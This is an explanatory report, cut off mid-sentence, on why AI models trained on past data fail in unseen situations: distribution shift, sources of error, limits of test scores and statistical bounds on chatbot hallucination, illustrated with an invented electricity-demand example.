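# Why AI models trained on past data can fail in situations the data did not contain

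## The argument and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect past cases along with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with the animal they show, or days paired with the amount of electricity a country used. An algorithm adjusts the model until its answers are close to the recorded ones, and people then use the model on cases whose answers they don't yet know. Sales forecasts and chatbots both work this way. A chatbot's examples are mostly stretches of text paired with the word that came next.

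An AI model learns statistical patterns from examples. One argument holds that it can therefore go wrong for three reasons: any estimate from a limited number of cases has a margin of error, the examples contain mistakes, and the future can bring situations that the examples never showed. Even if every mistake were corrected and there were enough cases to make the margin of error tiny, the data might still lack a certain kind of day or patient. The argument concludes that a model can fail without warning, even when trained on clean data.

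Kroll and Berzins (2022) come closest to stating the whole argument in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy. They argue that even if data measure exactly what they should, no practical dataset covers every event in a physical environment with unlimited possibilities. "Only the future of the past is represented in available data," they write. If an adversary builds a new vehicle, software that identifies vehicles in images will neither recognise it nor detect that it is new. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report on military systems for the United Nations disarmament research institute, goes further, calling such failures both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. They are plausibly inevitable for a system that runs for years in a changing setting, but a particular model may get through a particular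 month without one. The argument requires only that such failures can happen.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions situations that are missing from data because they are too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. Cleaning the data can also create gaps. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues describe someone who collects handwriting samples and discards the illegible characters. This reduces mistakes in the data but also removes difficult examples, and it removes more of some characters than others because people write some unclearly more often.

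In this report, a failure, or malfunction, is a wrong or harmful output in ordinary operation, when nobody has attacked the system, the hardware works, and the user wants something the system is supposed to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, uses "malfunction" more broadly. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the assessment's category of malfunctions includes possible loss of control as well as unreliability. Only unreliability matters for this argument. A badly chosen goal is a separate problem, because it could cause trouble even if the training data contained a perfect record of every situation. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers optimising a model to predict the next word when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

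### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

Most current systems use deep learning. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. A formula called the loss measures how bad each mistake is. For a forecast in gigawatts, the loss might be the square of the difference between the forecast and the recorded figure.

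Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, begins with three ingredients: a distribution over pairs of input x and correct output y, a loss L, and a class of candidate models. The distribution from which the examples come is the training distribution, meaning the mix of situations together with their frequencies. Given n examples, the algorithm looks for a model f that makes the average loss small:

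(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers would rather know the true risk, the average loss over all the cases the model could meet, but they cannot calculate it because they do not have all those cases. So they hold back some of the examples as a test set, train the model on the rest, and measure its loss on the test set. This helps detect memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its training examples will usually do badly on the test set.

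A good score carries over to later use on one condition. As Tamang and colleagues set out, if future cases follow the same distribution as the training examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the examples multiply, and a model with a low loss on a large record should have a low loss in use. The test cannot show whether this condition holds. Developers usually draw the test set from the same pool as the training set, so a situation that is missing from the pool is missing from both. (Even when the condition does hold, a finite sample leaves some probability, the missing mass, that the next case is of a kind it never contained.)

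The score is also an average, so it can be high even if the system does badly in some situations that the record does contain. Kroll and Berzins imagine a system that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from fixed-wing aircraft. If two parts in every hundred come from helicopters, the system could misidentify all of those and still score 98 per cent.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often explain AI's errors by calling it probabilistic, a word with two meanings. It can mean that the output is random. A chatbot usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. The word can also mean that the output is an uncertain estimate of something the input does not settle, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. A program with no randomness can produce such an estimate.

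The difference matters because developers can switch off the random draw. The program is then deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input, though that answer can still be wrong. Uncertainty in the estimates is harder to deal with. Kroll and Berzins point out that developers cannot repair a system with this uncertainty one case at a time, as they would traditional software, and have to judge it by how often its outputs are correct over many cases.

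### An example: electricity on a hot day

Tamang and colleagues say this problem is common in electricity forecasting, where models that learn demand from past usage, temperature and humidity fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. A simplified version of this example, with invented figures, shows how each of the three premises works.

In a cool country, people heat their homes with electricity. On days between 5 and 25°C, demand follows 60 − 0.5T gigawatts, where T is the temperature, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day scatter) of 1 gigawatt. Demand is therefore about 57.5 gigawatts at 5°C and 47.5 at 25°C. The record contains no day above 25°C. On such days the heating is off and air conditioning adds 1 gigawatt for every degree above 25°C, so true demand at 35°C is 57.5 gigawatts.

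For example, two models could be trained on 21 recorded days, one at each whole degree from 5 to 25°C. The first fits a straight line by least squares, meaning it minimizes the sum of squared errors, and gets close to 60 − 0.5T. The second finds the recorded day nearest in temperature and copies its demand. On test days from the same range, the line is typically off by about 1 gigawatt and the copying model by about 1.4, because the day it copies has its own scatter. Both models pass this test, but on a day at 35°C both predict too little demand. The line gives 60 − 17.5 = 42.5 gigawatts, which is 15 too low, and the copying model uses the 25°C day and gives 47.5, which is 10 too low.

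The data for both models were correct, but the forecasts still had two sources of error. The scatter of 1 gigawatt is irreducible error for any model that uses only temperature, because temperature alone does not determine demand. The fitted line also has an estimation error, because 21 days of data determine its height and slope only approximately. The textbook formula for a forecast from a fitted line combines the two into a standard error of about 1.0 gigawatt at 15°C and about 1.3 at 35°C. The forecast for the hot day is therefore 42.5 gigawatts, give or take 1.3, but it is off by 15. The standard error gives no warning of this failure because the formula assumes that the line stays straight, which no recorded day tested. A thousand more days between 5 and 25°C would nearly eliminate the estimation error, but the forecast would still be off by 15 gigawatts.

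If a clerk types 75.5 instead of 57.5 for the day at 5°C, the copying model will predict 75.5 for any day whose nearest recorded temperature is 5°C, but its other predictions will not change. The same error tilts the fitted line, which distorts its predictions across the whole range.

| Temperature | True demand | Fitted line | Nearest day | Fitted line, one typing error | Nearest day, one typing error |
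|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 75.5 |
| 25°C | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| 35°C | 57.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 47.5 |

All figures are in gigawatts and exclude daily scatter. Someone who checked the records could find and correct the typing error. Both models would then be as they were before it, including their errors at 35°C.

### Kinds of shift

The hot day is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the situations in which a model is used. A day at 35°C is also out-of-distribution, meaning that it is an input absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox presented to a program whose only categories are "dog" and "cat". The program will pick one of the two unless its developers have built in a way to decline to answer.

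In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking each input to its correct output stays the same. In symbols, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a car is the same, but the contrast and brightness of the images are new. The electricity example is also covariate shift, because the rule, including its upturn at 25°C, stayed the same and only the temperature was new.

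Label shift is a change in how often each correct output occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes it as a change in p(y) with p(x | y) constant. For example, suppose 80 per cent of patients with flu have a fever and 10 per cent of other patients do. In summer, when 1 patient in 100 has flu, a patient with a fever has about a 7 per cent chance of having it. In winter, when 20 in 100 have flu, the chance is 67 per cent. A model trained only on summer patients will therefore give far too low an estimate in winter, even though the symptoms of flu have not changed.

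Concept drift means that the rule changes over time, so the same input calls for a different answer. Kroll and Berzins mention software that predicts how popular an online post will be, which needs constant updating because the language of online conversation changes almost daily. Concept drift can make a model wrong even within the range where it passed its test. If households in the electricity example replace their heaters with more efficient ones, a day at 5°C no longer takes 57.5 gigawatts, and both models give wrong predictions for a temperature within that range.

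Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift depends partly on what the model receives as input. Fraunhofer ITWM's *Reliability of AI Systems* describes models that forecast supermarket sales and predict a rise every Christmas. In 2020 they forecast poorly because the first year of the pandemic was unlike anything in their data. For a model that receives only calendar dates, this was concept drift, because the same dates now came with different sales. For a model that also received infection numbers and government restrictions, it would have been a covariate shift, because those inputs would have had values far outside its past data. That model would still have had no earlier pandemic year to learn from.

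### Shift without failure

A shift in the data does not always make a model perform worse. A year in which every day is between 12 and 18°C is a covariate shift from a record that runs from 5 to 25°C, but the fitted line would do at least as well in that year as it did in its test. Tamang and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that a model chosen for its low loss on the training data will perform poorly once the distributions differ, and so do Kroll and Berzins in saying that performance in the real world is necessarily lower than in tests.

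*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that under covariate shift the best possible classifier is in theory the same before and after. The danger is that training has fitted the model to the wrong mix of inputs. A model that had somehow learned the upturn at 25°C would work in any summer. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), which deals with traffic signals, accordingly treats covariate shift as simply a lack of data that more data can cure "when possible". One recorded heatwave would have shown the upturn, but until one happens, a forecaster can only assume something about hot days. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states more generally that without an assumption about the nature of the shift, meaningful prediction on the new cases is not feasible.

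Today's largest models learn from so much text and so many images that far fewer situations are new to them, which makes the link between distribution shift and failure even weaker. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* says only that such models "can occasionally produce unacceptable errors" under distribution shift. Their remaining weaknesses still fit the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, although developers are making progress on some of these limitations.

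## Errors that remain when the data are clean and the future resembles the past

Both models in the electricity example failed at 35°C because their record stopped at 25°C. Any model would still make errors even if the record included one day at each whole degree from 5 to 35°C, every figure was correct, and later years brought the same mix of temperatures.

Part of this error is irreducible because it comes from things other than temperature, such as public holidays and factory closures. A model that also received a calendar could predict some of it, so error is irreducible only relative to a model's inputs. The same is true in the flu example. In winter, when 20 patients in 100 have flu, a program whose only input is whether the patient has a fever does best by diagnosing flu in everyone with a fever and nobody else. Even with the records of a billion patients to learn from, it would still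 be wrong about 12 patients in every 100: 8 who have a fever without flu and 4 who have flu without a fever.

Chatbots run into this limit when a question leaves out a necessary detail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some real-world questions are unanswerable whatever the size of the model.

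Estimation error, by contrast, shrinks as the record grows. If the scatter has variance σ² and the record holds n days, estimating the line's height and slope adds 2σ²/n to the average squared error, or about 0.06 for 31 days. Ten times as many days would cut this added error to a tenth.

The third source of error is the model class, the set of rules a type of model can represent. Demand falls as the temperature rises to 25°C and increases above that, so no straight line can fit it. The best possible line through the longer record is almost flat, and an endless record would lead to the same line. It gives 51.1 gigawatts at 35°C, where true demand is 57.5, and 52.2 at 25°C, where true demand is 47.5.

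For squared errors, the parts simply add up:

average squared error = irreducible error + error from the model class + estimation error

| Model, trained on 31 days | Irreducible | Model class | Estimation | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.0 GW |
| Line with a bend at 25°C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 GW |
| Copy of the nearest day | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 GW |

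The first four columns of figures are in squared gigawatts, and the typical error is the square root of the total. The copying model can follow any curve, but its forecasts include all the random variation of the day it copies. Averaging several days at similar temperatures would reduce its error. More data would barely help the straight-line model, because a straight line cannot follow a curve.

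Language models have had limits of this kind too. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability each time. At least half its answers will therefore be wrong, however much text it learned from.

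Letter counting is a newer case. In ten trials, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Kalai and colleagues infer that, if the two had similar training data, the fault lay in the V3 model. The task is hard partly because such models receive text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of single letters.

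### How much a test score can establish

Even if the world does not change, developers can only estimate a model's error rate by testing it on a sample of cases. If a model gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, its measured error rate is 2 per cent. The standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or 0.27 percentage points, which gives a range of 1.73 to 2.27 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and with only 400 cases and 8 errors the margin would be 1.4 points.

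The margin of error is wider for a small group within the test. In Kroll and Berzins's imagined aircraft system, helicopter parts made up only 2 per cent of cases, which would be 200 in a test of 10,000. If the system misidentified 20 of those, its error rate on helicopter parts would be 10 per cent, give or take 4 points. To reduce that margin to the 0.27 points for the whole test, a developer would need tens of thousands of helicopter parts.

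A system with a low error rate on single cases can still fail often on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the time. Half of all attempts fail by step 69. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, a system would need to succeed 99.99 per cent of the time at each step.

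Multiplying the success rates relies on the strong assumption that steps fail independently. With the same failure rate per step, 99 per cent of tasks would succeed if all the failures fell in the same 1 per cent of attempts, and none would succeed if every attempt contained exactly one failure. A system that checks its work and repairs earlier mistakes also does better than multiplying gives, because it can recover from a failed step.

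The chance of error compounds in the same way over a long answer. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If each of a biography's 100 statements had an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, 63 per cent of such biographies would count as errors. Many of them would still be useful, and Kalai and colleagues accept that counting the falsehoods instead would be natural.

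### The chance that the next case is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample. It can be estimated from the sample itself, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases in the sample.

Suppose the operator of a fleet of delivery robots has sorted 1,000 logged incidents into kinds, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent.

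If we remove one incident at random from the log of 1,000, the other 999 will include another of the same kind unless that kind appeared exactly once. This is true of 40 incidents, so the chance of finding no match is 4%. The next incident relates to the full log in almost exactly the same way as the removed incident relates to the other 999, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 4%.

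The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the probability of kind i, and suppose that incidents are independent. Kind i is absent from a sample of n with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum over all kinds of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Kind i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n leaves the sum of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

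This is the expected missing mass of a sample with one incident fewer, and the two sums differ by at most 1/n. Nobody needs to know the individual probabilities or even how many kinds exist.

An estimate from a single sample can be wrong by chance. Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true missing mass. At 95 per cent confidence, this margin is half a percentage point for a million incidents but 16 points for 1,000, which is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 4 per cent. The actual error is usually far smaller, because the guarantee must hold even for the worst possible distribution.

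The size of the missing mass depends on how people sort the cases. If the electricity company recorded temperatures to a thousandth of a degree, almost every day would be a new kind of case, yet the bent line would still predict those days well. Whether a model fails on a new kind of case therefore depends on whether what it learned from other cases applies.

More data reduces the missing mass, but sometimes slowly. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point to power-law distributions, in which a few kinds are very common and many are very rare. In such data, a constant share of the kinds often appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

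### Long records without a failure

The same log may contain no fires at all, which limits how likely a fire can be but does not make one impossible. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 incidents without a fire, the limit is 3 in 1,000.

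Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Traffic in the United States was killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no more deadly, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

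Those distances are so long because deaths are rare. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the failure-free distance for them is only 3.9 million miles. A developer can therefore gather good evidence about injuries long before it can do so for fatal crashes.

The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions, which is hard to maintain for twelve years. If engineers change the software, the earlier miles were driven by a different system. If they updated Kalra and Paddock's fleet once a month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. The older miles are still useful evidence if the update was small, but engineers have to judge how much weight to give them, because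 the formula doesn't include the effects of an update, and one that prevents one type of crash might cause another.

Moving to a new operating area has a similar effect. A hundred million miles on dry, wide suburban roads contain few trials of icy hills, so they put only a loose limit on the failure rate there. (The mix of situations has then changed, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Why a model trained on true statements produces false ones

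Researchers have used the missing mass to explain hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

To rule out mistakes in the training text as a cause of errors, Kalai and Vempala assume that every fact in it is true. They also assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents come independently from a distribution that never changes, and that the model generates statements without a prompt. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts, such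 as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules that a model could learn.

The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate statements. Such a model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the text from which the training documents came. Calibration does not require much knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated.

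Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect calibration after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They show that if the model's probabilities above some threshold were too high or too low on average, multiplying them all by a constant would reduce the loss. A training algorithm that lowers the loss wherever it can should find such an easy improvement.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the training data. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 30 per cent of new documents would contain facts missing from that data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 30 per cent of its total probability to statements outside its training data. Most such statements are false. For example, Alexa Wilkins had only one of the countless lunches she could have had last Tuesday. Nothing in the training data indicates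 which one, so the model gives nearly all of the 30 per cent to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound that holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, half of which contain facts that appear only once, and there are a billion possible falsehoods for every fact. The third term is then negligible and the last is 0.007, so at least 49.3 per cent of the model's statements are false. With only 100 documents, the last term would be 0.7, which would make the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

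This simple version also assumes what Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Real facts often violate this assumption. If the training data show that someone eats the same lunch every day, the next lunch is easy to guess. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker bound for worlds that are only roughly regular, and they acknowledge that a real model might hallucinate less than the ideal one because the world is messier.

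Calibration alone does not, in general, force a hallucination rate much higher than this bound. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises its training data and generates random unseen statements just often enough to match the share of facts seen once. The program would be useless as a chatbot, but it is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

The theorem also doesn't explain some familiar hallucinations, such as invented references. Most published articles appear several times in a large collection of web text, in reference lists and on their authors' pages, so few of them are facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. In the terms of the electricity example, this would be an error from the model class, which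 a better model could avoid.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues then dropped two simplifications by adding prompts and allowing the answer "I don't know". They also derived the result from the more general idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

The proof uses a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. In a hypothetical test, half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are drawn at random from a list of E plausible errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as invalid otherwise.

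If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E. Mistakes of this sort therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate in generation as to the judge's error rate on the test.

Now suppose the judge rejects some valid statements, which together make up 10 per cent of the training text and so 5 per cent of the test. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold must also make up about 10 per cent of what it generates. The valid ones cannot account for much of that, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 10 per cent must be errors, which is again twice the judge's error. Together the two cases give

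generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration at the threshold.

Birthdays show how this leads back to facts seen once. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the judge has nothing to go on and is wrong half the time on average. Twice that error, added up over all such people, is the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues find that with at least 99 per cent probability

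error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. They put it informally: if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the formula gives 18 per cent. With 10,000 examples the correction for sample size alone is 90 percentage points, so the formula gives no information. The result is meant for very large datasets, and there it is fairly tight. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate in the case of 100 million examples would be at most 20.1 per cent.

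The inequality for the judge also covers other causes of error. If no setting of a model's weights produces a good judge, every version of the model must generate errors. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove the result about trigram models. Some questions have answers that the input fully determines but no feasible computation can find, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message, which a model can't decrypt however much true text it trains on.

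### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data they controlled. They took 20,000 true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more often than others and drew training sets of 5,000. On these sets they trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and counted how many of 5,000 generated records were not among the true ones.

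When a few films dominated the data, the researchers could vary the share of facts that appeared only once from 0 to 80 per cent. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 45 per cent. When they drew the repetition counts from a bell curve, the share stayed between about 70 and 90 per cent, and its relationship with the hallucination rate was much weaker.

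Miao and Kearns then made the models worse calibrated by counting some of the training records twice, which raised the models' probabilities for those records above their true frequencies. Hallucinations fell by up to 50 per cent. When they doubled the whole training set, the effect disappeared, because every probability returned to its original value. This is good evidence for the trade-off in the theorem, since the researchers changed the calibration directly while the share of facts seen once stayed the same.

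The evidence that facts seen once cause hallucinations is less clear. A bigram model uses only the previous item, so it can join the star of one film to the director of another, and some of its hallucinations must come from that limitation. Miao and Kearns report that models using more of the preceding items hallucinated less but showed the same relationships, so the limitation is probably not the whole explanation.

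They also gave invented statements to Gemini, a large language model from Google, and asked it for more. Over 100 rounds, hallucinations increased as the share of facts seen once rose from 10 to 90 per cent. They found no relationship with the bell-curve data. Because Gemini received the statements in its prompt, this experiment tests how a model continues a list, not what it retains from pretraining.

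### Models that can decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not answer every question. They describe a program that answers what it can using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it does not contradict the theorem, because ordinary text rarely contains that reply and the program is therefore badly calibrated as a model of text. Since a model can decline to answer, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

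Developers already train models further after pretraining, which can lower the hallucination rate but worsen calibration. Kalai and Vempala reproduce charts for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this further training and less closely afterwards. The charts fit the theory but do not test it, because calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of generated statements.

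Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing partly because of how people score them. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They published a later version of the work in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

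They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then lose a point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while a model that is 95 per cent sure would gain half a point. The penalty makes it worthwhile to abstain from doubtful answers, but a model must still recognise which of its answers are doubtful. A later section examines how well models do that.

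### Does every new statement risk being false?

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training statements are true, any false statement must come from outside them, so hallucination requires innovation. Conversely, if at most K of U unseen statements are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones, any unseen statement the model generates is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/U, which is close to 1.

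Das and Srivastava also show that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still produces new statements. They derive a bound from the innovation rate that does not weaken as the number of training documents grows. Kalai and Vempala's bound does weaken if one assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so under that assumption it does not rule out that a large enough collection could eliminate hallucination.

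This argument depends heavily on how it defines a hallucination. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no standard of truth beyond the source of the data. If the training text is a sample of Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia does not contain is a hallucination, even if it is true. That definition is reasonable for facts such as birthdays or what someone ate for lunch, which a model would rarely guess correctly, but not for subjects with patterns to learn. Das and Srivastava cite a proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) that an algorithm which sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that all belong to it.

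*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) criticises the regularity assumption. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true ones are extremely rare, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. But in science, existing results make some untested ideas more plausible than others. The paper therefore divides unseen statements into a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and a much larger remainder to which the regularity assumption still applies.

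On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). A model produces on average one hallucination for each discovery if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and nine if every candidate has a one in ten chance. Under these assumptions, facts seen once indicate how much probability a calibrated model gives to statements outside its record, so they help set both the maximum and minimum rate of discovery.

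To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. They varied the share of facts that appeared once in the training data and counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that postdated the model's knowledge. Raising that share led to more discoveries in both families. Differences in the diversity of the training data did not explain the relationship, which weakened when repeated training made the models worse calibrated.

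## What theory says when the future differs from the past

Nearly all the results so far assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Without that assumption, a model can perform perfectly on the training range and still make arbitrarily large errors outside it.

Two hypothetical countries have identical records of electricity demand, all from days between 5 and 25°C. At 35°C, demand is 57.5 gigawatts in the country where households own air conditioners and 47.5 in the country where nobody does. A forecaster who has only the records must give both countries the same forecast for a day at 35°C. Because the true figures are 10 gigawatts apart, that forecast will be wrong by at least 5 gigawatts in at least one country.

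Zhao proves the general version. Suppose some situations occur in use but never in training, and consider two possible worlds whose correct answers are opposite in those situations and the same everywhere else. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them. In the missing situations, any answer its model gives is right in one world and wrong in the other. If these situations make up 10 per cent of cases in use, the model's errors on them, as a share of all cases, add up to 10 per cent across the two worlds. In at least one world, then, the model gets at least 5 per cent of all cases wrong, however many examples it was trained on.

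This rules out a guarantee but does not show that every model will fail. A forecaster who assumed that people in hot countries buy air conditioners would do well in the first country, although that assumption would have come from outside the record.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published a broader result, a "no free lunch" theorem. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learning method gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems.

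For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has ten possible inputs and the past data contain the answers for eight. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever a model predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two of them and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, it gets half the answers right, and so does a model that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

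The average treats every possible rule as equally likely, and nearly all possible rules are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones. For a string of coin tosses, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). The chance of saving at least 20 bits is therefore at most about 1 in 500,000, however long the string.

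Real data can often be compressed much more than random data. If a model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 90 per cent, a suitable code can store that answer in about 0.15 bits instead of 1. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of various tables of data and two standard image collections. In most cases, the compressed labels and the description of the network together took up much less space than random labels would. The researchers also found that networks tend towards simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs could learn from tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements when the tables were rearranged as images, and even untrained language models gave higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones.

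This is a good reply to Wolpert's theorem, because nobody has to learn rules drawn at random from all possible rules. It is a weaker reply to the problem of new situations, which Goldblum and colleagues treat separately. A preference for simplicity can even mislead, as in the electricity example, where it would favour the straight line over the line with a bend.

### A ceiling on the error

Developers can limit the error in new situations if they know enough about how these relate to the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove such a limit for models that sort cases into two classes:

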